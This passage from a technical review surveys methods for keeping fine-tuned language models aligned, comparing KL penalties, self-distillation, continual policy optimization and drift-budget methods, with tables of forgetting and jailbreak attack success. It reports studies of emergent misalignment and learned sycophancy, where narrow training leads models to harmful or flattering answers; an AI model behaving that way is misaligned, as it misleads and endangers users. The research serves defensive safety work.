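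| | Brief refusal | Refusal with alternative | Compliance | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 98.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.93 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is six times as large for the model that has lost a style of refusing as for the one that has become dangerous. Reverse KL is slightly larger for the dangerous model, which is the order most developers would want. This advantage grows when the reference is nearly certain. For the earlier fall in refusals from 99.9% to 50%, reverse KL is 2.76 nats, about four times the forward KL. Reverse KL therefore seems better for preventing new harmful behaviour, and forward KL for preserving the full range of what the reference can do.

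The comparison changes when the divergence is the whole training objective. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL from the data to the model, while penalized reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL from the model to the reward-tilted reference. Forward KL is mass-covering, but here it trains the model to cover the new data, which may contain none of the old behaviour, so it does not necessarily forget less.

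Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan work this out for a model with two modes in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The old behaviour p_o and the new behaviour p_n are bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their centres. The model is a mixture that gives weight w to an old component and 1 − w to a new one. It can forget the old behaviour if w falls to zero or if the old component moves away from the centre of p_o.

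Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone minimizes KL(p_n || model). When the two modes don't overlap and both components are already correct, this loss is ln[1/(1 − w)], where w is the model's weight on the old mode. The loss is 0.69 at w = 0.5, 0.11 at w = 0.1 and zero at w = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even though the model represents it perfectly. The same collapse occurs with any two distinct distributions, whether or not they are bell-shaped or overlap.

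For reinforcement learning, the theory uses reverse KL to a target that contains the old behaviour with weight α, so the loss is lowest at w = α. Only responses that could belong to either mode put pressure on an old component that is already correct. The bound on the overlap between the modes shrinks as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

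The crucial assumption is that the target already contains what the model should retain. Minimizing reverse KL to p_n alone would also drive w to zero, while Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that forward KL retains the old mode with weight λ if a fraction λ of the training data comes from it. The two main results therefore differ as much because of what their targets contain as because of the direction of the divergence. This supports using a reference model, since the reward-tilted reference inherits old behaviour from π_ref.

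The model is also much simpler than a language model. It has no prompts, and each component has its own centre, so the theory leaves out interference through shared weights.

The theory does identify a practical weakness of reverse KL. Once the old behaviour becomes rare in the model's own samples, a batch may contain no examples of it. If its share of the samples, w, is 0.01, a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing none, and that step resembles training on new data alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest mixing in some old samples and reweighting the batch to keep the average gradient the same. With a tenth of the batch drawn from old behaviour, the chance of missing it falls below 0.1%.

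There is also evidence that training a model on text it generates limits forgetting without an explicit penalty. Lambert reports an experiment from *RL's Razor* in which forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task's data, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions to a new task that had low divergence. The forgetting was mostly of general abilities, so the relationship may be weaker for refusals.

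### Older and related methods

The output penalty is older than large language models. Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem proposed *Learning without Forgetting* for image classifiers that must learn a new task when the old training images are no longer available. Before the update, they run the original network on the new task's images and record its predictions for the old task. They then train the network to give the correct new labels while still producing the recorded predictions. For example, a network that learned to recognize objects and is now learning to recognize scenes is trained to keep assigning the same object probabilities to each scene photograph.

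This is a forward-KL penalty with a frozen reference, computed on new inputs. Li and Hoiem also soften the recorded probabilities by taking their square roots and rescaling them, so that unlikely answers count for more. A split of 99.9% and 0.1% becomes about 97% and 3%. This could help with refusals, where the reference is often close to certain. But the method preserves old behaviour only as far as the new inputs elicit it.

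Another variant compares the models' hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. The penalty is the squared distance between them, summed over chosen layers ℓ and positions t:

β · Σ_ℓ Σₜ ‖h_ℓ,ₜ(θ) − h_ℓ,ₜ(θ₀)‖²

Matching internal states is stricter than matching outputs, since two networks can reach the same answer through different internal states. It could detect internal changes like those Elcock and colleagues observed while measured behaviour was recovering. They found correlations of up to 0.95 between changes in alignment-related internal directions and changes in behaviour. However, a correlation does not establish that keeping those directions fixed would preserve the behaviour, and the stricter constraint may block harmless internal changes that a new task requires.

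Learning without Forgetting is an early example of self-distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output distribution of a teacher model, and in self-distillation the teacher is a copy of the student. A frozen copy given the same prompt can only preserve what the model already does, so to teach something new it needs information that the student lacks.

### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

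Shenfeld and colleagues supply that information in the prompt. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), relies on the ability of a language model to follow an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a task prompt x and an expert's demonstration c of how to answer it.
2. Let the student generate a response from x alone.
3. Give the teacher both x and c, with an instruction to answer in its own way, and compute its next-token distribution at each position of the student's response.
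4. Change the student's weights to reduce the divergence between the two models' distributions, holding the teacher fixed.
5. Move the teacher's weights φ a small way toward the student's: φ ← aθ + (1 − a)φ, with a between 0.01 and 0.05.

If showing the model a demonstration makes it behave roughly like the tilted optimum, the policy that penalized reinforcement learning would have reached, then training toward that behavior needs no reward function. The implied reward for a response y to a prompt x, given a demonstration c, is ln π(y | x, c) − ln π(y | x), which is positive when the demonstration makes the response more likely. The loss has no separate penalty for distance from a reference, so closeness depends on the teacher (the model with the demonstration) already being close to the student (the model without it).

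Shenfeld and colleagues checked this assumption on the task of choosing the right software tool for a user's request. The original seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the examples, and all of them when its prompt included the matching demonstration. The prompted model diverged from the original by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

The derivation uses reverse KL, but in practice forward KL worked best. The student still generates the responses, and only the direction of the comparison at each token changes. The source of the text and the direction of the divergence are therefore separate choices, although people often treat them as one when they discuss forward and reverse KL.

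The main experiments trained the same Qwen model on three tasks and measured its average score on six benchmarks of earlier abilities. One baseline, called re-invocation, applies ordinary fine-tuning and then trains the model to match the frozen original on general-purpose prompts. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the six-benchmark average.

| Training | Science questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
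|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then re-invocation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most one point on the earlier benchmarks. Re-invocation recovered between 45% and 81% of what fine-tuning had lost, with almost no drop in performance on the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on the three tasks in succession, it retained each skill while learning the next under SDFT, but not under ordinary fine-tuning. Training on fixed responses from the same teacher gave worse results on tool use, so part of the benefit comes from having the student generate the text.

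None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The two that come closest to measuring aligned behaviour are TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and IFEval, which tests whether it follows explicit instructions. After ordinary fine-tuning on science questions, TruthfulQA fell from 47.9 to 36.8 and IFEval from 74.3 to 35.3. With SDFT, they fell to 46.5 and 66.8. The 7.5-point loss in instruction-following is not trivial, but it is not visible in the average score.

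SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On the science questions, a three-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, but SDFT was ahead by four points at seven billion parameters and seven points at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. SDFT also had trouble making large changes to a model's style, such as getting it to write out its reasoning when it had not done so before.

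### Frozen and moving teachers

SDFT resembles an output penalty, but its teacher is a moving average of the student's weights rather than a frozen aligned model. At a = 0.02, the starting checkpoint's direct share of that average is 13% after 100 steps and 0.2% after 300. Two passes over the 20,000 medical examples take 1,250 steps at a batch size of 32. If the student slowly becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests, the teacher does too, and no term in the loss pulls either back to θ₀.

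Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a frozen teacher, which still saw the demonstrations. Training was stable, but the student learned less because the teacher did not improve with it. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable, since small random changes reinforced themselves. The moving average was a compromise between the two. They judged the moving average by performance on the new task, which is not enough to tell whether a fixed or a moving reference is better for alignment.

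Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis of SDFT suggests that the moving teacher needs a pull toward a fixed point. In their model, the teacher follows the student, but the demonstrations also provide this pull. If the pull is greater than zero and training starts close enough to the fixed point, both models converge to it and retain as much old behaviour as the demonstrations imply. With no pull, the teacher is only an average of past students, and this guarantee disappears. Even with a pull, demonstrations of chemistry problems may imply very little about refusals. The theorem also assumes reverse KL, so it doesn't strictly cover the forward-KL version that worked best.

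*iSDFT* (2026), a later paper on the same method, describes SDFT as the choice with maximum plasticity, because it treats the teacher's distribution as the complete solution instead of an indication of which way to move. A developer who wanted more stability could keep SDFT's teacher and add a penalty toward the frozen aligned model. With reverse KL for both terms, the best distribution at each token would be a geometric average of the two:

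π ∝ teacher^{1/(1+β)} · reference^{β/(1+β)}

At β = 1, the teacher and the aligned reference have equal influence. A token with very low probability under the reference then stays fairly unlikely unless the teacher assigns it a high probability. The reference stays fixed as the student changes.

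## On which prompts must closeness be measured?

An output penalty is an average over prompts, which in most training recipes come from the new task. These prompts are already in the batch, so using them adds little work. But a developer who fine-tunes an aligned model on programming problems mainly wants to preserve its answers to other prompts, such as requests for weapons advice, and programming data contain few such prompts.

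Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request, and an update raises the probability that the model complies with it from 1% to 99%. The KL divergence on that prompt, which happens to be the same in both directions, is:

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

If the outputs on the other 999 prompts stay the same, the average divergence is only 0.0045 nats. With β at 0.05, the newly dangerous answer therefore adds about 0.0002 to the loss. A trivial change in style can produce just as large an average. For example, shifting one fifty-fifty choice of word to 55–45 on every prompt gives an average divergence of 0.005 nats.

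About 94% of batches of 64 prompts would not contain the harmful request. If the training data have no such requests, they add nothing to the penalty, however the model now answers them. If a developer drew a tenth of the penalty's prompts from requests like this one, and the model's answers to all of them flipped, the average would be 0.45 nats.

A penalty measured on programming problems could still protect refusals indirectly, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. The evidence conflicts on how far this protection extends.

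### Divergence on the new task as a predictor

The most optimistic evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), an earlier paper by the first author of the SDFT paper. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many versions with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, varying settings such as the learning rate. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. They measured the language model's forgetting on six benchmarks of general ability. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only with large losses on the benchmarks.

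To find out what determines the loss, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment that they could run hundreds of times. A three-layer network first learned to classify 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. The digit task was to name any digit of the right parity, so an image of a 4 had five correct answers (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8). Two networks could therefore be equally accurate but distribute their probability very differently among the correct answers.

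One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another divided the even digits between 0 and 4 and the odd ones between 1 and 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. When the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL from the original network, measured on digit images, runs from all the methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, the figure Lambert cites. In the language-model experiments the R² was 0.71, and the researchers attribute the lower value to noise in the estimates.

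To go beyond correlation, they also worked out which fully correct set of label probabilities was closest to the original network's predictions for each image, and used those probabilities as targets for ordinary supervised training. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation that divergence matters, because it changes the divergence without changing the training method.

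The paper's theory explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. If a model's answer is correct with probability p, the closest distribution that is always correct is the original with its wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. Its reverse KL from the original is −ln p, or 1.39 nats for a model that starts at 25% accuracy and 0.11 for one that starts at 90%. With a pass-or-fail reward, each policy-gradient step moves the model toward this filtered version of itself. The proof that training ends at the closest correct solution requires conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

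Shenfeld and colleagues tested distance in weights and several other measures as rival explanations in the small network. Total variation in this table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

| Measure of change from the original network | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
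| Fisher-weighted weight distance | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Squared change in hidden activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

Some networks moved far in weights and forgot little, and others forgot a lot after a small movement. The result for Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because the researchers computed the Fisher information on inputs from the old task. The distance should therefore approximate the divergence on the old task's clothing images, at least for small changes, but the changes in these runs may have been too large for the approximation to hold. All the output distances in the table use digit images from the new task. The comparison shows that KL on the new task predicts forgetting better than weight distance does, but it doesn't test whether KL on the old task would predict it better still.

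### A weaker relationship across tasks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on following explicit instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks the model had not been trained on, including competition mathematics and two safety datasets. When they trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the arithmetic puzzle, supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered its average accuracy on the other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that grades each response against others to the same prompt, raised accuracy on the puzzle by 60.4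 points without lowering the average on the other tasks.

However, the correlation between forgetting and forward KL on the new task was only 0.52 across 18 runs, which covered two small models, three tasks and three training methods. The square of this correlation, 0.27, is the figure to compare with an R². The results for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters suggest why the correlation is low. Each cell gives the KL divergence in nats, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

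| Training | Instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

A divergence of 34.9 nats on the arithmetic puzzle came with a loss of less than one point, while a divergence of 3.0 nats on general knowledge came with a loss of 14 points. Divergence differs so much in scale between tasks that pooling them hides the relationship within each one. When calculated separately for each task from the published figures for both models, the correlation between divergence and loss is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks.

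Those higher correlations come from only six runs each, and they depend heavily on the gap between GRPO and the two supervised methods. In the six comparisons between the supervised methods, the run with the larger divergence forgot more in only two. KL on the new task therefore separates training that causes little forgetting from training that causes a lot, but it may be a poor guide for choosing between two runs that both diverged a lot.

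Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the new task's prompts. At β = 0.05, the penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except in instruction-tuned Llama models. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to training on text from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh answers to train on at the start of each epoch, but answers generated only once, by the initial model, weren't enough.

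### Divergence on earlier tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that a penalty on the new task's prompts constrains the wrong quantity. What matters for an earlier task is the divergence on that task's prompts, and they prove a bound that uses it:

|old score − new score| ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

The scores are average rewards on the earlier task before and after the update. B is the range of the reward and H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the average forward KL per token over the old model's responses to the earlier task's prompts.

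The proof first bounds the change in average reward by B times the total variation between the two models' response distributions. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. Summing the divergence over tokens gives H times D.

The bound is loose for long responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 nats per token allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound allows a loss of 100 points, the full range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. It is mainly useful for identifying which prompts matter. Divergence on the new task can replace D only if the new prompts resemble the old ones.

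Luo and colleagues also suspected that earlier experiments understated forgetting, because models may have seen older benchmarks during pretraining. They assembled five image-based reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, route-finding, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the original models scored poorly and assigned low probability to the correct answers. Some of the tests go beyond the training examples. For route-finding, they report that training uses routes of 2 to 10 steps, while routes of 11 to 15 steps appear only in the test set.

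They trained Qwen vision-language models with two, four and eight billion parameters on the five tasks, one after another. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the average accuracy over the five tasks, with each task measured immediately after the model learned it. The second is the average over all five tasks at the end of training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with the probability of whole responses.

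| Training | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
| GRPO | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the new task | 48.8 → 42.3 | 58.7 → 52.2 | not reported |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but models still lost between 9 and 15 points. Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, but their results support a more favorable view. With the penalty, average forgetting fell from about 11 points to 6.5 in both models tested. The smaller model also learned seven points less, so it ended with lower accuracy, but the four-billion-parameter model learned almost as much as it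 did without the penalty and finished nearly four points higher. A penalty measured on the new task's prompts seems to reduce forgetting somewhat, though how much it limits learning varies.

### Continual Policy Optimization

If the earlier prompts are no longer available, a developer can't compute the divergence on them. Luo and colleagues therefore use the Fisher approximation to replace the divergence with a weight-space penalty, then replace the Fisher values with a record of which weights moved most. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), repeats these steps for each task:

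1. Train on the task, penalizing movement in a protected set of weights. The set is empty for the first task.
2. In each block of weights, find the fraction that moved furthest during the task.
3. Add those weights to the protected set and save the current model as the next reference.

With N weights in the protected set, the penalty is:

(λ/N) · Σ |θᵢ − θ_prev,ᵢ|, summed over the protected weights

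Step 2 relies on the theory that policy-gradient training moves sensitive weights further. Under simplifying assumptions, a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher value times a coefficient that depends on how closely the weight's gradients follow the reward. If this coefficient is similar for all weights, ranking them by movement correctly ranks them by sensitivity.

With CPO, the two larger models lost only about two points by the end. Luo and colleagues also measured the divergence on earlier tasks directly, and it stayed much lower with CPO than with GSPO, especially in the later stages. But the smallest model still lost 11.5 points with CPO, compared with 14.8 with GSPO.

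In the four-billion-parameter model, protecting a random set of weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as GSPO. Protecting the weights that had moved most gave 67.3% with an absolute-value penalty but only 57.4% with a squared penalty, although the squared penalty is closer to the Fisher formula that motivated the method. A squared penalty pulls less as a weight nears the reference, so many small changes can accumulate, while an absolute-value penalty pulls equally hard at any distance and can hold a weight almost exactly in place. CPO may therefore work as much because it nearly freezes the right weights as because it approximates the divergence on old prompts.

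If CPO were applied to alignment, the first update after alignment would have no penalty, because the protected set starts empty. To avoid this, developers would have to treat alignment as the first task and compare the aligned checkpoint with the one from before alignment. Even then, the method could miss weights that alignment training hardly changed, as Wang and colleagues' importance scores can.

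### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared on the same terms. Shenfeld and colleagues obtained their best fit, 0.96, with a single pair of tasks, where a given change on the digit task seems to correspond to a fairly stable amount of damage on the clothing task. There is no reason for the same rate to apply to arithmetic puzzles and general knowledge, and it doesn't in the data from Chen and colleagues. The fit for language models, 0.71, is probably a better guide to what a developer would find, though it comes from one model family at a moderate size.

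The papers also test different claims, since a measurement can predict forgetting and still work poorly as a penalty. Suppose the answers to a new task depend on one weight, while refusals depend on that weight and a second one. If ordinary training always moves the two weights together, divergence on the new task will accurately predict the loss of refusals. A penalty on that divergence will hold the first weight in place but leave the second free to move, so refusals will erode more than the measured divergence suggests. This would fit the penalty's weak effects in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, although neither group tested this explanation.

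The number and kind of tasks probably matter too. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. measured forgetting after one task, whereas Luo et al. trained on five unfamiliar tasks in a row. In a simulation by Chen et al., reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did.

For alignment, the most important gap in these studies is what they counted as forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues and Luo and colleagues measured abilities such as answering factual questions and reading charts. Chen and colleagues included safety datasets, but calculated their overall correlation from an average over safety and other tasks. A model could do well on all these measures and still have stopped refusing one uncommon kind of request. So the results support tracking divergence on the new task as a warning sign that takes little compute, but they are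 a weak basis for relying on it to protect rare behaviour.

### Penalties on alignment prompts

The direct solution is to compute the penalty on prompts that elicit aligned behaviour. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in a deliberately difficult case in *Selective Generalization*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice. Training on narrow bad examples like these can cause broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. The model was supposed to learn the bad advice while staying aligned on every other subject. To help keep it aligned, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, which did not cover all the situations in the test.

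Adding these examples to the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the same examples, gave a better trade-off. Combining this penalty with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, worked best of the seven methods compared. Stronger alignment still came with weaker learning of the medical task.

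The penalty's advantage over the mixed-in examples may come partly from better targets. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL from its data, so training on answers sampled from the reference model should be nearly equivalent to the penalty. When a reader of the post raised this point, one of the researchers replied that the example answers had come from elsewhere. Some were good only in comparison with the rejected alternative. The mixed-in examples therefore taught the model to imitate a particular set of mediocre answers, while the penalty used the prompts and text only to compare the model with its aligned original. Developers could get some of the penalty's advantage by having the reference model write the example answers.

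In a second experiment, they trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model learned to confirm false answers as well, including some about medicine and capital cities. The alignment data consisted of corrections of false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, but a method that removes the part of each training step that conflicts with the alignment examples did best. The results varied widely over six random seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

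The choice of prompts had a large effect. In the divisor experiment, correcting false divisor answers prevented the model from agreeing with them, but corrections on more distant subjects did not. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simpler setting, where a Gemma model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. Retraining it on words for positive emotions, with the colours swapped, reduced its accuracy on every other category of word to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category, such as food, taught the model the right answer for that word but usually not for others in its category. Using five words improved accuracy across the category and sometimes beyond it. Accuracy was hardest to recover on words for negative emotions.

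The researchers observed this overfitting when they mixed alignment examples into the training data, but they did not demonstrate it for the KL penalty. A penalty gives the model more information about each prompt because it covers the whole vocabulary, but it gives no direct information about prompts outside the set. A narrow set could therefore plausibly fail in a similar way. The safest choice is a varied set that includes requests close to the new task, where the new training is most likely to interfere.

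Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use a chosen set of reference prompts earlier in the process, to decide which examples to train on. They define drift as the forward KL from the original model, averaged over the reference prompts. The same inequality that Luo and colleagues use then limits how much more often the model can give bad answers:

average increase in the probability of a bad answer ≤ √(drift / 2)

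A drift of 0.02 nats limits the average increase in compliance to 10 percentage points, and a drift of 0.0002 nats limits it to one. Because these are averages over the reference prompts, the set should consist mostly of the requests that matter. In the rare-prompt example, the model has almost entirely stopped refusing the one harmful request, yet average compliance over all 1,000 prompts has risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

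Jung and colleagues use the Fisher approximation to find the small update that improves the new task most within a fixed drift budget. When the limits on drift and on the size of the update both bind, its direction is:

Δθ ∝ −(F + αI)⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the new task's loss, F is the Fisher information on the reference prompts, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number that depends on the two limits. If two weights have equal gradients but Fisher values of 0.09 and 0.01, then with α = 0.01 the update moves the second weight five times as far as the first. The method then selects training examples whose combined gradients approximate this update, and fine-tunes on them as usual.

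Jung and colleagues ran tests that included programming, medical questions and emotional-support conversations. They report competitive performance on the new task with less damage to the behaviour they had specified. The method can do less when the new task and the reference behaviour depend on the same directions in the weights, because any example that helps one then disturbs the other. It also calculates the safe direction at the starting checkpoint. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can bend training toward sensitive directions. If so, the calculation may become less accurate as the update proceeds, whereas a penalty on the same prompts would keep measuring the divergence throughout training.

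## How much alignment do the penalties preserve on ordinary tasks, and what do they cost?

A penalty can always reduce drift by preventing the model from learning, so a useful test reports both how much the aligned behaviour changed and how well the model performs the new task, from the same run. Elcock and colleagues measured the widest range of aligned behaviour, while Alssum and colleagues reported attack success and task scores side by side. Both groups trained on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming, with a frozen aligned model as the reference.

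### Drift on fifteen aspects of alignment

Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics or programming problems. Before and after training, they tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy, social bias, acceptance of correction or shutdown, and instruction-following. Supervised fine-tuning without a penalty moved these scores up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and about as many scores improved as got worse. Safety, factuality and controllability often changed the most.

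They then added a reverse-KL penalty, computed over the whole vocabulary at each position of the new task's training text. They tested three penalty strengths on a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with three billion parameters. Splitting the alignment tests into finer parts gave 112 results for each strength.

| β | Mean drift (percentage points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
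| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The last three columns come from an equivalence test, which counts a score as equivalent only if the data rule out both a fall of five points or more and a rise of that size. If the data establish neither equivalence nor a shift, the result is indeterminate. A non-significant result on an ordinary significance test wouldn't establish that the behaviour survived, because that test can miss a change when the benchmark is too small.

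This standard is hard to meet on a small benchmark. If a model scores about 50% on 250 prompts both before and after training, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Even an observed change of zero would then fail the test. Passing would take at least 540 prompts, and some of the hallucination tests had only 250. Many results are therefore indeterminate partly because the benchmarks are small. The fall in shifted results from 32 to 13 is clearer evidence that the strongest penalty worked.

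The weakest penalty achieved very little. It reduced mean drift by 9%, which could be chance because each run used a single random seed, whereas β = 0.5 cut drift in half. The loss function suggests a reason for this pattern. If the reference gives probability q to a token in the recorded answer, the loss with reverse KL is lowest at the probability p that satisfies:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[q/(1 − q)] + 1/(βp)

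With q = 0.2, p is above 0.999 at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.10, but only about 0.77 at β = 0.5. The model can therefore still fit the new data almost perfectly at the two lower strengths. Real training stops before it reaches these values, but the calculation suggests that β = 0.5, the strength that halves drift, also starts to limit learning. The drift averages do not measure how much the penalty reduced a model's skill in mathematics or programming.

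The penalty also tended to undo improvements from plain fine-tuning, moving those scores back toward their original values as β increased. Mean drift measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a lost improvement registers as a success. A developer whose aligned checkpoint has known faults should check the individual scores, since a strong penalty will tend to preserve those faults too.

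### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Elcock and colleagues also trained all four models with GRPO, using automatic checks of the answers as the reward. Task performance improved, while the alignment scores moved by only 1.53 points on average. Of the 60 combinations of model and metric, 47 were equivalent to the original and three had shifted, compared with 32 equivalent and 18 shifted after supervised fine-tuning. All three shifts were in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

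They conclude that reinforcement learning preserves alignment better than supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty. This is probably right for their settings, but the 1.53 and 2.29 averages are not directly comparable because they cover different models and break down the scores differently. The reinforcement learning runs also used a small KL penalty (β = 0.005), a half or a quarter of the learning rate, and fewer than half as many training steps. These differences may explain some of the advantage.

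### Internal changes as a warning sign

To compare behaviour with internal change, Elcock and colleagues took pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether a choice is power-seeking or neutral. They averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the texts of each kind, and used the distance between the two averages to measure how clearly the model separates the two kinds internally. They then divided the distance after training by the distance before, so a ratio below 1 means the separation has shrunk.

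For each of the seven concepts tested, the ratio correlated significantly with the change in behaviour. The correlation was 0.81 for refusals (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92) and 0.57 for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The KL penalty also restored some of the internal separation. After the Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at the higher strengths.

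A developer could compute these ratios during training without generating and grading long answers. But the correlations were negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so the same fall in a ratio can accompany better behaviour for one concept and worse behaviour for another. The developer would need to calibrate each ratio against actual behaviour before using it as a warning.

### Attack success and task scores side by side

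Alssum and colleagues aligned a base Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on 10,000 examples. They then trained low-rank adapters for three epochs on 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film review sentences labelled positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 programming examples. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, followed by the score on the new task, both as percentages.

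| Training | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Hidden-state matching | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC appears too weak on mathematics, where accuracy fell by one point but two-thirds of the attack success remained. It appears too strong on code, where it removed four-fifths of the attack success but the number of test problems solved fell from 34 to 14 out of 164, a drop too large to be chance.

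Hidden-state matching, which here compared only the two models' last hidden states on the user's own data, did much better. On code, the model solved three fewer problems than without a penalty, which could easily be chance. On mathematics, it lost 4.4 points, about 1.7 standard errors on a 500-problem test, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

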